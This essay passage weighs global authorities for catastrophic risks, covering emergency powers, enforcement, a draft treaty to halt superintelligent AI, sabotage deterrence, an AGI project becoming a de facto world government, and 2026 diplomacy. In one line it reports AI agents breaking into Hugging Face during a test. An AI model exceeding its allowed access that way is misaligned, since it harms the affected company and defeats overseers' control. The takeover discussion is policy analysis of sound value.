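A narrow mandate would stop an agency for dangerous laboratories from setting taxes or rewriting school textbooks. World federalists would go further and leave every decision to the lowest level of government that can handle it. But someone has to interpret the mandate, and its words can come to cover more than was first intended. The governments that gave the Security Council power over threats to the peace in 1945 were mainly thinking of war. In 2014 the Council decided that the Ebola epidemic in West Africa was such a threat. Few people objected, because the Council was trying to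 help, but a less benevolent body could stretch its mandate in the same way.

Separating the bodies that detect, judge and punish would make it harder for one official to accuse an enemy, convict him and carry out the sentence. The nuclear system partly works like this, since the IAEA inspects and the Security Council decides on sanctions. But a guilty state with powerful allies would need to block only one of the bodies to escape punishment. If each of the three bodies did its job 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a guilty state would be punished only about 73 per cent of the time. Separation would also protect nobody if the same faction controlled all three bodies.

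If troops stayed under national command, as they could in Wendt's world state, the authority could not use them against a member unless other governments agreed. But those governments might refuse to fight when they should. One country might also supply most of the troops and gain most of the control, as the wars in Korea and Kuwait suggest.

Requiring a large majority makes mistaken enforcement less likely but necessary enforcement harder. In a hypothetical vote, ten states decide whether to use force against a laboratory, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of judging the danger correctly.

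| Votes needed out of ten | Chance of acting on a real danger | Chance of acting on a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97 per cent | 1 in 160 |
| 8 | 68 per cent | 1 in 13,000 |
| 10 | 11 per cent | 1 in 10 million |

If governments make the same errors, they would get less protection than the table suggests. It might still be right to require a large majority for a military attack and a smaller one for an inspection, because an unnecessary inspection does much less harm.

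If a power has an expiry date, those who want to keep it must win a vote to renew it, but that may not be hard. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris terrorist attacks of November 2015, and its parliament extended it six times. When it ended two years later, a new law made several of the emergency powers permanent. An expiry date can also let a minority end something that most states still want, as when Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

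Courts can protect people the authority treats unfairly. In 2001 a UN Security Council committee ordered countries to freeze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda, without giving him a hearing. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the European measure freezing his assets, and the Security Council later created an ombudsperson to review such cases. The court could rule this way because the Security Council did not control it. A world government might control every court, and if it didn't, defectors could look for one that would excuse them from the government's orders.

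Courts are also vulnerable when people need them most. During India's emergency in the 1970s, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government changed the constitution to limit judges' power to review emergency declarations. Voters then removed Gandhi in an election she had chosen to hold. The Israel Democracy Institute notes that India later reversed the change.

### Can anyone be allowed to leave?

A right to leave would give members some protection against all of these failures, but it conflicts with universal enforcement. A state that refuses the laboratory ban could leave the authority and carry on, while barring it from leaving would remove the protection that Somin considers so important. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A government that wants a bomb is especially likely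 to decide this, as North Korea did.

An authority could let states leave all its arrangements except the ban on the most dangerous experiments. The right to leave would protect them from an authority that raised taxes or suppressed their languages, but not from one that used the ban as a pretext to invade.

Another compromise is to let a group of states end the authority's powers, but not a single state. Suppose those powers lapsed whenever four of the authority's ten members withdrew their support. A lone defector could not escape the ban, but an authority that abused its power would risk losing all of it. The rule would fail if four members wanted to run dangerous experiments. Like any other written limit, it would also need some way to make the authority obey, in this case by giving up its powers when it lost the vote.

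### Mutual restraint

Some people who want radical change to end the danger of nuclear war still reject a world state. Deudney says this is because they fear it would become a totalitarian despotism that would be hard to check. His alternative is "negarchy", a word he coined for an order based on mutual restraints. In a review of Deudney's book *Bounding Power*, Inoguchi (2008) contrasts negarchy with anarchy, which has no authoritative order, and hierarchy, where order comes from subordination.

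Deudney argues that people are secure when something restrains violence. Oceans, mountains and weak weapons once provided some of that restraint without anyone planning it. Now that missiles can reach almost anywhere in less than an hour, people have to build the restraints. A world ruler would restrain everyone else without being restrained by anyone. Deudney therefore wants arrangements that protect people from both war between states and despotism.

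His historical example, in *The Philadelphian system* (1995), is the American Union between 1787 and 1861. The federal government had a small army, and the states had their own militias. When farmers in western Pennsylvania violently resisted a tax on whiskey in 1794, President Washington called up nearly 13,000 militiamen from four states, and the rebellion collapsed. In 1812 the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut opposed a war with Britain and refused to put their militias under federal command. The states could therefore help the federal government enforce a law, but could also deny it soldiers for a war they opposed.

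But weak central power also protected tyranny within the states. By 1860 slaveholders held nearly four million people in bondage, and the federal government had neither the legal power nor the strength to free them. When the states divided into two large blocs over slavery, they could no longer restrain each other, and civil war followed.

In the nuclear age, the same approach would mean eliminating as many nuclear weapons as possible and increasing the time anyone would need to use one. Deudney cites the writer Jonathan Schell, who argued that deterrence would persist in a weaker form even after complete disarmament, because states would still know how to rebuild their weapons. Oppenheimer and his colleagues had relied on a similar idea when they proposed spreading nuclear plants among several countries. The ability to rebuild would restrain a global authority too, since states could rearm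 if it became oppressive. But a defector could use the same ability to break the ban. If rebuilding took a month, states could quickly resist a tyrannical authority, but inspectors would have little time to stop a defector. Inspectors would have plenty of time if it took five years, but a tyrannical authority would also have plenty of time to act before states could rearm.

Deudney also thinks nuclear arsenals have made states more secretive and less accountable to their citizens. This is a reason to doubt that a global institution should have its own nuclear weapons, a possibility Bostrom suggests.

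Inoguchi admires the theory but complains that Deudney does not explain how the world would reach such an order without too much violence and too rigid a hierarchy, the two things the theory is meant to avoid. He asks how anyone would persuade nuclear states to give up their weapons, and whether the United States would lead the way. These questions are fair, because the American states agreed on mutual restraint before any of them could destroy the others within hours.

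### When do written limits hold?

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), Weingast argues that limits on rulers last only if they are self-enforcing, meaning that rulers do better by respecting them. Citizens can make the limits self-enforcing if enough of them will resist a ruler who breaks the rules. But they have to act together, because a person who resists alone usually gets hurt without stopping the ruler.

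*The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast 2005) begins with a simple society of a ruler and two citizens. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the ruler wants to take 3 units from the first citizen. If both citizens resist, the ruler fails, but each citizen loses 1 unit in the struggle. If only one resists, the ruler takes the 3 units anyway.

The second citizen would lose nothing today by standing aside. Helping makes sense only if standing aside would create more than a one in three chance of losing 3 units in a later attack by the ruler. If the ruler offers the second citizen 1 unit to stand aside, that chance would have to be more than two in three. A global authority could similarly give some states vaccines or light inspections while it mistreated others.

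*An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* gives three conditions for a self-enforcing constitution. The limits must be public and clear, the constitution must be a bargain that benefits both rulers and citizens, and it must advance citizens' interests inclusively. The enforcement clause in the 1215 Magna Carta allowed 25 barons to seize King John's castles and lands if he broke the charter. But John had agreed to the charter only after rebels captured London. He had the pope annul it within about ten weeks, and civil war broke out. The barons had a clear, written right to resist, but the king still expected to do better by fighting.

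For a global authority, a clear rule would be one such as "inspectors may never enter a private home", rather than "inspectors may enter when necessary". If inspectors entered one anyway, every government would know that the authority had broken the rule and would expect the others to know it too. But a rule this strict might prevent inspectors from finding someone making a disease in a kitchen. And no rule would be self-enforcing if the authority could defeat all the states combined, or could use its surveillance to arrest their leaders before they agreed to resist.

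States that can resist the authority can also shield a defector from it, even when the authority is behaving well. If any four of the ten states can defeat it, a defector that persuades three others to take its side is safe from punishment. The authority could therefore stop a lone offender that nobody wanted to defend, and would be fairly easy to restrain if it threatened many states at once. It would be much less useful when a danger divided the world into blocs. One or two powerful protectors have been enough to weaken sanctions on North Korea and Iran.

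### Powers that are meant to be temporary

An authority might have modest powers most of the time and much greater ones in an emergency. The Roman Republic had an arrangement of this kind. When a war was going badly, for example, a consul could name a dictator, who outranked all the other magistrates for up to six months. According to Roman tradition, Cincinnatus was made dictator in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and resigned after about two weeks. Dozens of other dictators served over the next 250 years, and they seem to have given up the office as expected.

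The dictatorship fell out of use after 202 BC. Sulla revived it in 82 BC, after his army had captured Rome, this time with no fixed time limit. He had many of his opponents killed before he resigned. Caesar became dictator for ten years in 46 BC and for life in 44 BC. The time limit had lasted while other people could enforce it. Early dictators led citizen soldiers who went home after a campaign, and other aristocrats could have united against a dictator who refused to leave. By Sulla's time, soldiers relied on their general for land and money.

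About nine in ten modern constitutions have emergency provisions. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* calls them paradoxical because they suspend parts of the constitutional order so that governments can restore it. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) point out that the extra powers give governments a political incentive to declare emergencies. They also study when governments break even the emergency rules. Rafael Trujillo declared martial law and imposed emergency taxes after a hurricane struck the Dominican Republic early in his rule, and he stayed in power until his assassination in 1961.

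Bjørnskov and Voigt built an index that compares countries by scoring their constitutions on six points. Three concern how easily a government can declare an emergency: who declares it, who has to consent, and what counts as a reason. The others concern the powers the government gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending basic rights, seizing property or censoring the press.

Economists have used this index to test whether emergency powers save lives, comparing up to 122 countries that suffered natural disasters between 1990 and 2011. Natural disasters suit this test because governments do not cause them to gain power, as they might provoke a riot. The economists allowed for the number of people each disaster affected and for the country's population, income and form of government. More people died where the constitution gave the government greater emergency powers, and the power to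 suspend basic rights seemed to explain most of the difference. In the more serious disasters, governments with greater powers also violated rights such as freedom from torture to a greater extent. The ease of declaring an emergency made no clear difference to the number of deaths in the main comparison.

These results do not prove that emergency powers cause deaths. The effect was about the same whether or not the government declared an emergency, which would be odd if the powers themselves did the damage. Countries whose constitutions give rulers such powers may be bad at disaster relief for other reasons. But the study does not support the idea that governments save more lives when they can set rights aside. It also suggests that an authority's designers should worry at least as much about what it may do in an emergency as about how many votes it needs to declare one.

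The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracy was 75 per cent more likely to decline under a state of emergency than without one. Part of the difference is probably because wars and uprisings both weaken democracies and lead governments to declare emergencies. Most democracies that declare an emergency return to normal, though often with outside help, including from trading partners and allies that expect them to.

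National emergencies also tend to have a recognisable end. The flood recedes or the army retreats, and people start asking when they will get their rights back. But a simple method for making a deadly disease would remain dangerous for as long as anyone remembered it. The authority could truthfully say that the danger was as great as ever each time its emergency powers came up for renewal.

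## Who would enforce a halt to superintelligent AI?

A method for building a dangerously capable AI would be as hard to forget as one for making a deadly disease. The most detailed plan for stopping anyone from building such an AI is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Four members of the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published it in November 2025. MIRI's leaders expect artificial superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, to kill everyone if anyone builds it with methods like today's. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers knew how to build it safely, which could take decades.

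The halt would have to cover every country, because Scher and colleagues think a superintelligence would threaten everyone wherever it was built. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They don't know how much longer it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

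The argument depends on how likely the catastrophe is. The MIRI team thinks even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents put the chance lower. A government could also accept the 10 per cent figure but doubt that a treaty would reduce the risk much.

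### Counting operations and chips

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of simple calculations on specialised chips. The draft limits the total number of these calculations, which engineers call FLOP.

| Operations in one training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve the run in advance and may monitor it |
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden, with possible exemptions for safe uses such as medical technology |

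Many existing models are over the upper limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶, or 500 times the limit, for Grok 4 in 2025. Companies seldom publish these figures for their newest models, but the leading ones are very probably over the limit too.

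People could keep using these older models. Developers have released many of them for anyone to download, so nobody could take them back. The draft would instead limit their further training to 10²³ operations, to prevent large improvements.

Scher and colleagues set the limits low partly because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Better algorithms also cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 10²⁴ in a little over four years. About four years after that, it would take 10²², and anyone could train it without asking permission.

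The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. If the ban slowed improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year, the same two steps would take about 11 and 23 years. The MIRI team thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. That is much less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera. But if enough research continued in secret, people could eventually train a dangerous model on home computers. The team doubts that anyone could monitor all of these computers, and thinks it would be wrong to try.

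The rules on chips are meant to make the limits on training enforceable. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a declared site that inspectors could visit. Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters and move them to such sites. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about a week to perform 10²² operations, two years to perform 10²⁴, and a thousand years to match the training of Grok 4. A cheat would have to hide thousands of chips or find a way to train one model across many small clusters.

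AI chips, like uranium, have few suppliers, which would help inspectors. Most of the chips come from factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. Under the draft, Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

### Two governments with a veto

An executive council would run the treaty. Its first members would be the United States and China, which could add others. The council would make decisions only by consensus, and each member could veto anything proposed by the technical body that handled daily work. The council would appoint the head of that body and could dismiss them. In an emergency, the head could tighten the limits without asking the council first, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

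Suppose a Brazilian company wanted to train a medium-sized model. It would have to show the technical body all its code and data, and use only approved techniques. It would then need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at its data centre, and either could refuse. If Brazil declined to join the treaty, members would deny it AI chips and the equipment to make them.

If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. If these failed, they could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project, presumably including cyberattacks and bombing. The treaty would create no army, so states would have to punish violators and physically stop them themselves. In practice, the two strongest states would do most of this.

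For nearly every country, this would be close to a global authority with enforcement power, but the United States and China would have no authority above them. Baruch wanted to abolish the veto for atomic violations, whereas this draft gives these two governments a veto over almost everything. The council has to approve challenge inspections, so on a plain reading of the text either government could block one at its own data centres. The MIRI team borrowed the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the accused state has no veto.

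The team defends the arrangement as realistic. No treaty could work without both countries, and neither is likely to submit to a body it can't control. A small council can also react quickly. Each government would keep spying on the other, and the draft is designed to help them.

The two governments might also abuse their position together. The technical body could exempt an activity from the upper limit if the body's head considered it safe. Since the council would choose the head, the United States and China could agree to let their own projects grow while restricting everyone else's. The other members could complain, but they would have given up control of the chips they needed to compete.

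### If Washington or Beijing defects

If one of the two openly broke the treaty, the other could impose sanctions, attack the project or join the race, none of which is attractive. Putting the chips in known places would make an attack easier, which Scher and colleagues hope would discourage defection. But every government would also have its chips collected in its own territory, ready to use.

A defector might not need its chips for long. In about two weeks, a million H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed could match the computation used to train Grok 4. Nobody knows how much more a superintelligence would require, but other members might have very little time to respond. The MIRI team acknowledges this problem. If members destroyed their chips and chip factories, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but the team decided against this so that people could keep using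 today's AI.

The United States and China would also face different risks. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it knew about was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. China might reasonably want American chips destroyed first, as Gromyko wanted American bombs destroyed first.

A secret project would be harder to deal with than an open one, because each government would have to act on suspicion. Suppose a president thinks any race to superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. The president counts that outcome as a loss of 100, and surviving but losing the race as a loss of 20. Keeping the treaty while the rival cheats and wins has an expected loss of 28. Abandoning it, so that both countries race with equal chances, has an expected loss of 19. If the rival is honest, keeping the treaty brings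 no loss, so the president should abandon it only if the chance of cheating is above about 68 per cent.

If the president instead thinks a race has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, the threshold rises to 92 per cent. The treaty would therefore be most stable between two governments that both greatly feared superintelligence. Such governments are also the least likely to build it, though each would still want evidence that the other was equally afraid.

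### What the halt would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge other disadvantages. The world would give up useful AI systems, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets. The thresholds are guesses, and the definition of AI may be too broad. A new way of building AI that needed few chips could defeat the scheme.

They also concede that governments could misuse the power to track chips and researchers, but reply that the world is heading for something worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, and they might never have to give it up. This is a good reply if superintelligence is close. If it is many decades away, or impossible, governments would gain these powers without preventing any dictatorship.

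Matthew Barnett, who opposes an indefinite pause in AI development, argued in 2023 that such a pause would require something like a worldwide police state, because dangerous AI would keep getting cheaper to build. The MIRI draft tries to avoid this by banning the research that makes such AI cheaper. Whether the ban would work depends on how much progress a few thousand determined people could make in secret, or in a country that protected them.

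The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the number of operations used to train a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, because the relationship keeps changing. The MIRI team would also rather limit what models can do, but nobody can measure that before a model exists. They note that some newer models improve by doing more calculation when they answer a question, which a limit on training does not cover. Their limit may still be the best one available, but inspectors would have to keep revising it, and the United States and China would have to agree to each lasting change.

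### Sabotage without a treaty

In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence that needs no council or inspectors. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The rivals might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training run, and escalate to bombing the data centre.

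Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already more or less in this position, because each can wreck the others' projects and has a strong motive to. They want governments to make the threat clearer and safer, for example by building data centres away from cities and agreeing on which attacks would be a proportionate response.

The idea avoids the free riding that weakened Saint-Pierre's congress of princes, because a state that expects to be at its rival's mercy has its own reason to act. But it would protect only states capable of sabotage, and Kenya, for example, could not threaten an American data centre. It also wouldn't stop the great powers from advancing together until one of them made a mistake.

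Critics at RAND, an American research organisation, objected that the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state trying to stop a rival's AI project would have to strike first, based on a guess about what the rival was about to achieve. Two other critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubted that governments could see each other's progress clearly enough, or know whether sabotage had succeeded.

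These objections are especially serious if the threat has to last for decades. If there were a 5 per cent chance each year that one government attacked because it wrongly believed its rival was about to succeed, the chance of at least one mistaken attack in 20 years would be 64 per cent. The MIRI treaty relies on a similar threat between its two leading members, but inspectors would give each of them better information before it decided whether to attack. Sabotage may be more a fallback if the treaty fails than an alternative to it.

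### The first project as a world government

States could also stop racing by building advanced AI together. The MIRI team suggests that a cautious, globally monitored project might be one condition for ending the halt. But whoever ran that project might have far more power than the treaty's council.

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Rose Hadshar explain why in a tentative essay, *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026). They consider the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across all mental tasks.

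1. If people can make AGI follow instructions, the project has to decide whose instructions it follows. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board.
2. AGI might quickly design better AI, which would design better AI still, until the project had a superintelligence.
3. The project might then be so far ahead that it could automate the economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from catching up.

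At that point the board would be a world government in practice, or a singleton in Bostrom's terms, even though no country had agreed to a world government. Whether to give the power back would be the board's own decision.

How likely this is depends mostly on the second step. If Chinese companies are about six months behind American ones, an American project would have to gain an overwhelming lead within about six months of starting to pull away. If the improvement took several years, rivals could copy it, steal it or threaten war. MacAskill and Hadshar say nobody knows how fast the improvement would be, but that the evidence does not rule out a very sudden jump.

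They think a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because the government of its home country has an army and could take it over. A group of countries is the most likely, because it could include every important supplier of chips and would leave fewer powerful states outside to oppose it. They still prefer a group, because if the project does come to rule the world, it would be harder to turn several governments into a dictatorship than one. They suppose that any democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of being inclined to autocracy. If a takeover required four such leaders to cooperate, the chance that all four were so inclined would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent.

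The calculation assumes that the leaders' inclinations are independent. But democracies often move in the same direction at the same time, and a war or a panic could affect all four. Even a 5 per cent chance of that would make the risk more than thirty times as high as the calculation implies. One reader of the essay similarly objected that political factions already cross borders, so a group of democracies might behave like a single electorate and fail all at once.

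MacAskill and Hadshar would admit only democracies, and would fix each country's share of the votes so that no country could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. The arrangement would expire after some years, as the first agreement for the satellite organisation Intelsat did, so that people could design a better one with the help of AI. They stress that these features look better if the project may become a world government, and that other considerations could outweigh them.

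Their group would exclude China, which the MIRI treaty would make one of its two most powerful members. They recognise that countries left out might steal the technology, neglect safety in order to catch up, or attack. They would offer these countries a large share of the benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. Sharing the benefits seems easier than making the promises credible, because a project that could disarm every army on Earth would have trouble proving that it never would, especially if its leaders were due to renegotiate its constitution in a few years.

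### What governments proposed in 2026

Governments began to take the subject more seriously in the summer of 2026, after AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories included the two countries' leaders, the German chancellor, the prime ministers of Canada and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission. None of the Security Council's five permanent members signed.

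The signatories asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI systems reached certain levels of ability. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That would make it mainly a body for detecting breaches. The call includes no power to stop a project or punish a country, and no request that anyone slow down. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call also doesn't create the institution or specify which levels of ability would matter.

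Two days later the Security Council discussed AI. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence" (Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*). He saw no reason to pause development and told other countries to make their own laws. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the meeting that no single country should dominate AI, and asked for international cooperation.

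Kratsios's objection to global control applies more clearly to a UN agency than to the MIRI treaty, which would give the United States a veto. His other objection, that there is no reason to pause, is more damaging to the treaty, because a government that believes this would not want a halt even if it controlled the enforcer.

Some campaigners thought the Finnish and Norwegian plan was too slow. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of the German group AlgorithmWatch said that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could already enforce existing laws against AI companies and hold their managers liable. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, Aguirre (2026) called on every country to license AI companies, ban the use of AI systems to improve themselves,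 and bar companies that broke safety rules from its market.

Market exclusion is rather like Nordhaus's climate club, because each large economy can impose it without waiting for the others. It could work against a company that needs European customers, but it would do little to stop a secret government project or a company that expected superintelligence to be worth more than all its present sales.

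The United States was more willing to deal with China directly. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week, they agreed to hold regular talks on what Trump prefers to call "super intelligence" and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The announcement did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

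The day before that speech, France launched a separate declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, along with several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and shut down systems that went badly wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). The promises are voluntary, and the French government announced no penalties for breaking them. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a Canadian law professor, agreed with the contents but said that without regulators to follow up "it will never work" (Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*).

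Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it sets no limit on how capable AI can become. Neither government announced a way to check that the other was complying. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

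The MIRI team would probably see some progress here, since its plan begins with measures to build trust and adds restrictions later. The incident channel could be such a measure, but it could equally remain just a way for two competitors to contact each other. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American commerce department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The United States is for now using such controls against China, whereas under the MIRI treaty the two countries would use them together against anyone who refused to join.

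## Are the dangers of a global authority greater than the dangers of doing without one?

An authority strong enough to halt work on superintelligence, or to close a laboratory in any country, might prevent one catastrophe and cause another. By a simple test, the authority is worth creating if the catastrophe risk it removes is greater than the risk of creating it plus the risk of lasting tyranny, weighted by the share of the future's value that the tyranny would destroy.

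| Quantity | Meaning | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | Chance of an existential catastrophe this century without the authority | 10 per cent |
| Share removed | Part of the baseline risk that the authority would prevent | 60 per cent |
| Creation risk | Chance that setting it up causes a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war | 2 per cent |
| Tyranny risk | Extra chance of a lasting world tyranny because the authority exists | 5 per cent |
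| Severity | Share of the future's value that the tyranny would destroy | All or half |

With these figures, the authority cuts the baseline risk from 10 points to 4. Creating it adds 2 points, and if a tyranny would destroy everything of value, the tyranny risk adds another 5. The total is 11 points with the authority and 10 without it, so the world should do without. If a tyranny would destroy only half of the future's value, the total with the authority is 8.5 and the answer changes. If the baseline is 20 per cent, the authority wins even in the worst case, by 15 points to 20. (Adding the risks slightly overstates the totals, because the world can't be ruined twice.)

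The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes this kind of comparison in *Singleton*. He counts a world government as acceptable if it is at least as good as any developed democracy today. He uses this modest standard because people who disagree about the ideal government can mostly agree that democracy would be better than despotism.

Armstrong also warns against long arguments about how to improve the authority, because an improvement affects the decision whether to create it only if it changes which option is riskier. If making all its records public cut the tyranny risk from 5 per cent to 3, the worst-case total would fall from 11 to 9, and the authority would become worth creating. With a baseline of 20 per cent, the authority would be worth creating with or without public records. One reader replied that the improvement would still matter to anyone who was going to create the authority,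 which seems right because it would still lower the risk by 2 points.

### How high is the baseline?

The best-known estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years is Toby Ord's one in six. He puts the risk from AI that is not aligned with human values at one in ten and from pandemics at one in thirty, but from climate change and nuclear war at only one in a thousand each. In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that he had rounded these figures, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had changed much since he published them.

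The philosopher David Thorstad quotes two other high estimates in *High risk, low reward*. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median 19 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100. The astronomer Martin Rees gave a 50 per cent chance that civilisation would collapse by then, though people might survive a collapse and rebuild.

If the baseline risk is one in six and the other figures stay the same, the risk is about 14 per cent with the authority and 17 per cent without it, even if a tyranny would destroy everything. But about ten of Ord's seventeen percentage points come from AI, as *Critical review of The Precipice* points out in challenging his estimate. Someone who thought the AI risk was 1 per cent would have a baseline of about 8 per cent, and the authority would then raise the risk to about 10 per cent. People's views on AI may therefore decide the comparison before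 they have considered governments.

Thorstad argues in the series *Exaggerating the risks* that several leading risk estimates look too high, and one part examines Ord's figure for biological risks. Ord worries that as biotechnology gets easier, the people able to use it are more likely to include someone who wants to kill everyone. This is a good reason to expect more attempts, but a weaker reason to expect that any of them would kill everyone.

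Ord's figure is also not quite the right baseline for the test. It includes the chance of an unrecoverable dystopia, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), so it already counts some of the risk of tyranny. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* says it is unclear whether his AI figure covers deliberate misuse, which could include a dictator using AI to take over the world. On the other hand, Ord assumes that people will make serious efforts to reduce the risks, and thinks the total would be about twice as high if they carried on as usual. If those efforts include strong global institutions, the risk without such institutions would be higher than one in six.

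### Would the danger pass?

The test covers one century, but the risk could continue for much longer. Jebari and Adler calculate that if it stayed at one in six each century, the chance of a catastrophe within a thousand years would be 84 per cent.

Thorstad's simplest model assumes the same risk, *r*, in every century, which makes the expected number of future centuries (1 − *r*)/*r*. This is 9 centuries at the 10 per cent risk without an authority, and 24 if an authority kept the risk at 4 per cent indefinitely. An authority that did so would look much better than it does over a single century. Even with a 7 per cent chance that tyranny or the transition ruined everything at the start, the expected future would be about 22 centuries. But if the 5 per cent risk of tyranny came back every century, the expected future would be only about 10 centuries, barely more than the 9 expected without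 an authority.

Many people who worry about existential risk expect a "time of perils" instead, in which the risk stays high for a few centuries and then permanently falls to a very low level. The value of reducing risk now depends heavily on how soon that fall comes. Thorstad imagines cutting this century's risk from 20 per cent to 18 per cent. If the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1 per cent per century, the cut is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, the cut is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity will probably not survive until the risk falls.

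Thorstad doubts that the risk would fall so far, because future technology may be more dangerous than today's. He also considers whether a more united humanity would make the world safe. A united world would have about 24 times as many people to protect as the United States does, but only about six times as many as China. He thinks that even a reason to prevent extinction twenty times as strong would reduce the risk far too little.

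Jebari and Adler reply that unity would help mainly by giving great powers less reason to fight wars, race to build weapons or neglect safety in order to win, rather than by making leaders care about more people. This is a good answer to Thorstad's point about population, though they admit that the size of the benefit is hard to predict.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. Even a small chance of lasting safety could matter a great deal. If the risk of extinction were 0.1 per cent per century, humanity could expect to survive about 1,000 centuries, so a one in ten chance of getting the risk that low is worth about 100 centuries.

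How long the authority should last also depends on what makes the world safe. If better vaccines and other defences did so after two centuries, a permanent authority would still pose a risk of tyranny but have little left to prevent. But if the authority itself was keeping the world safe, as Jebari and Adler expect, abolishing it would bring the danger back.

### The authority's own figures

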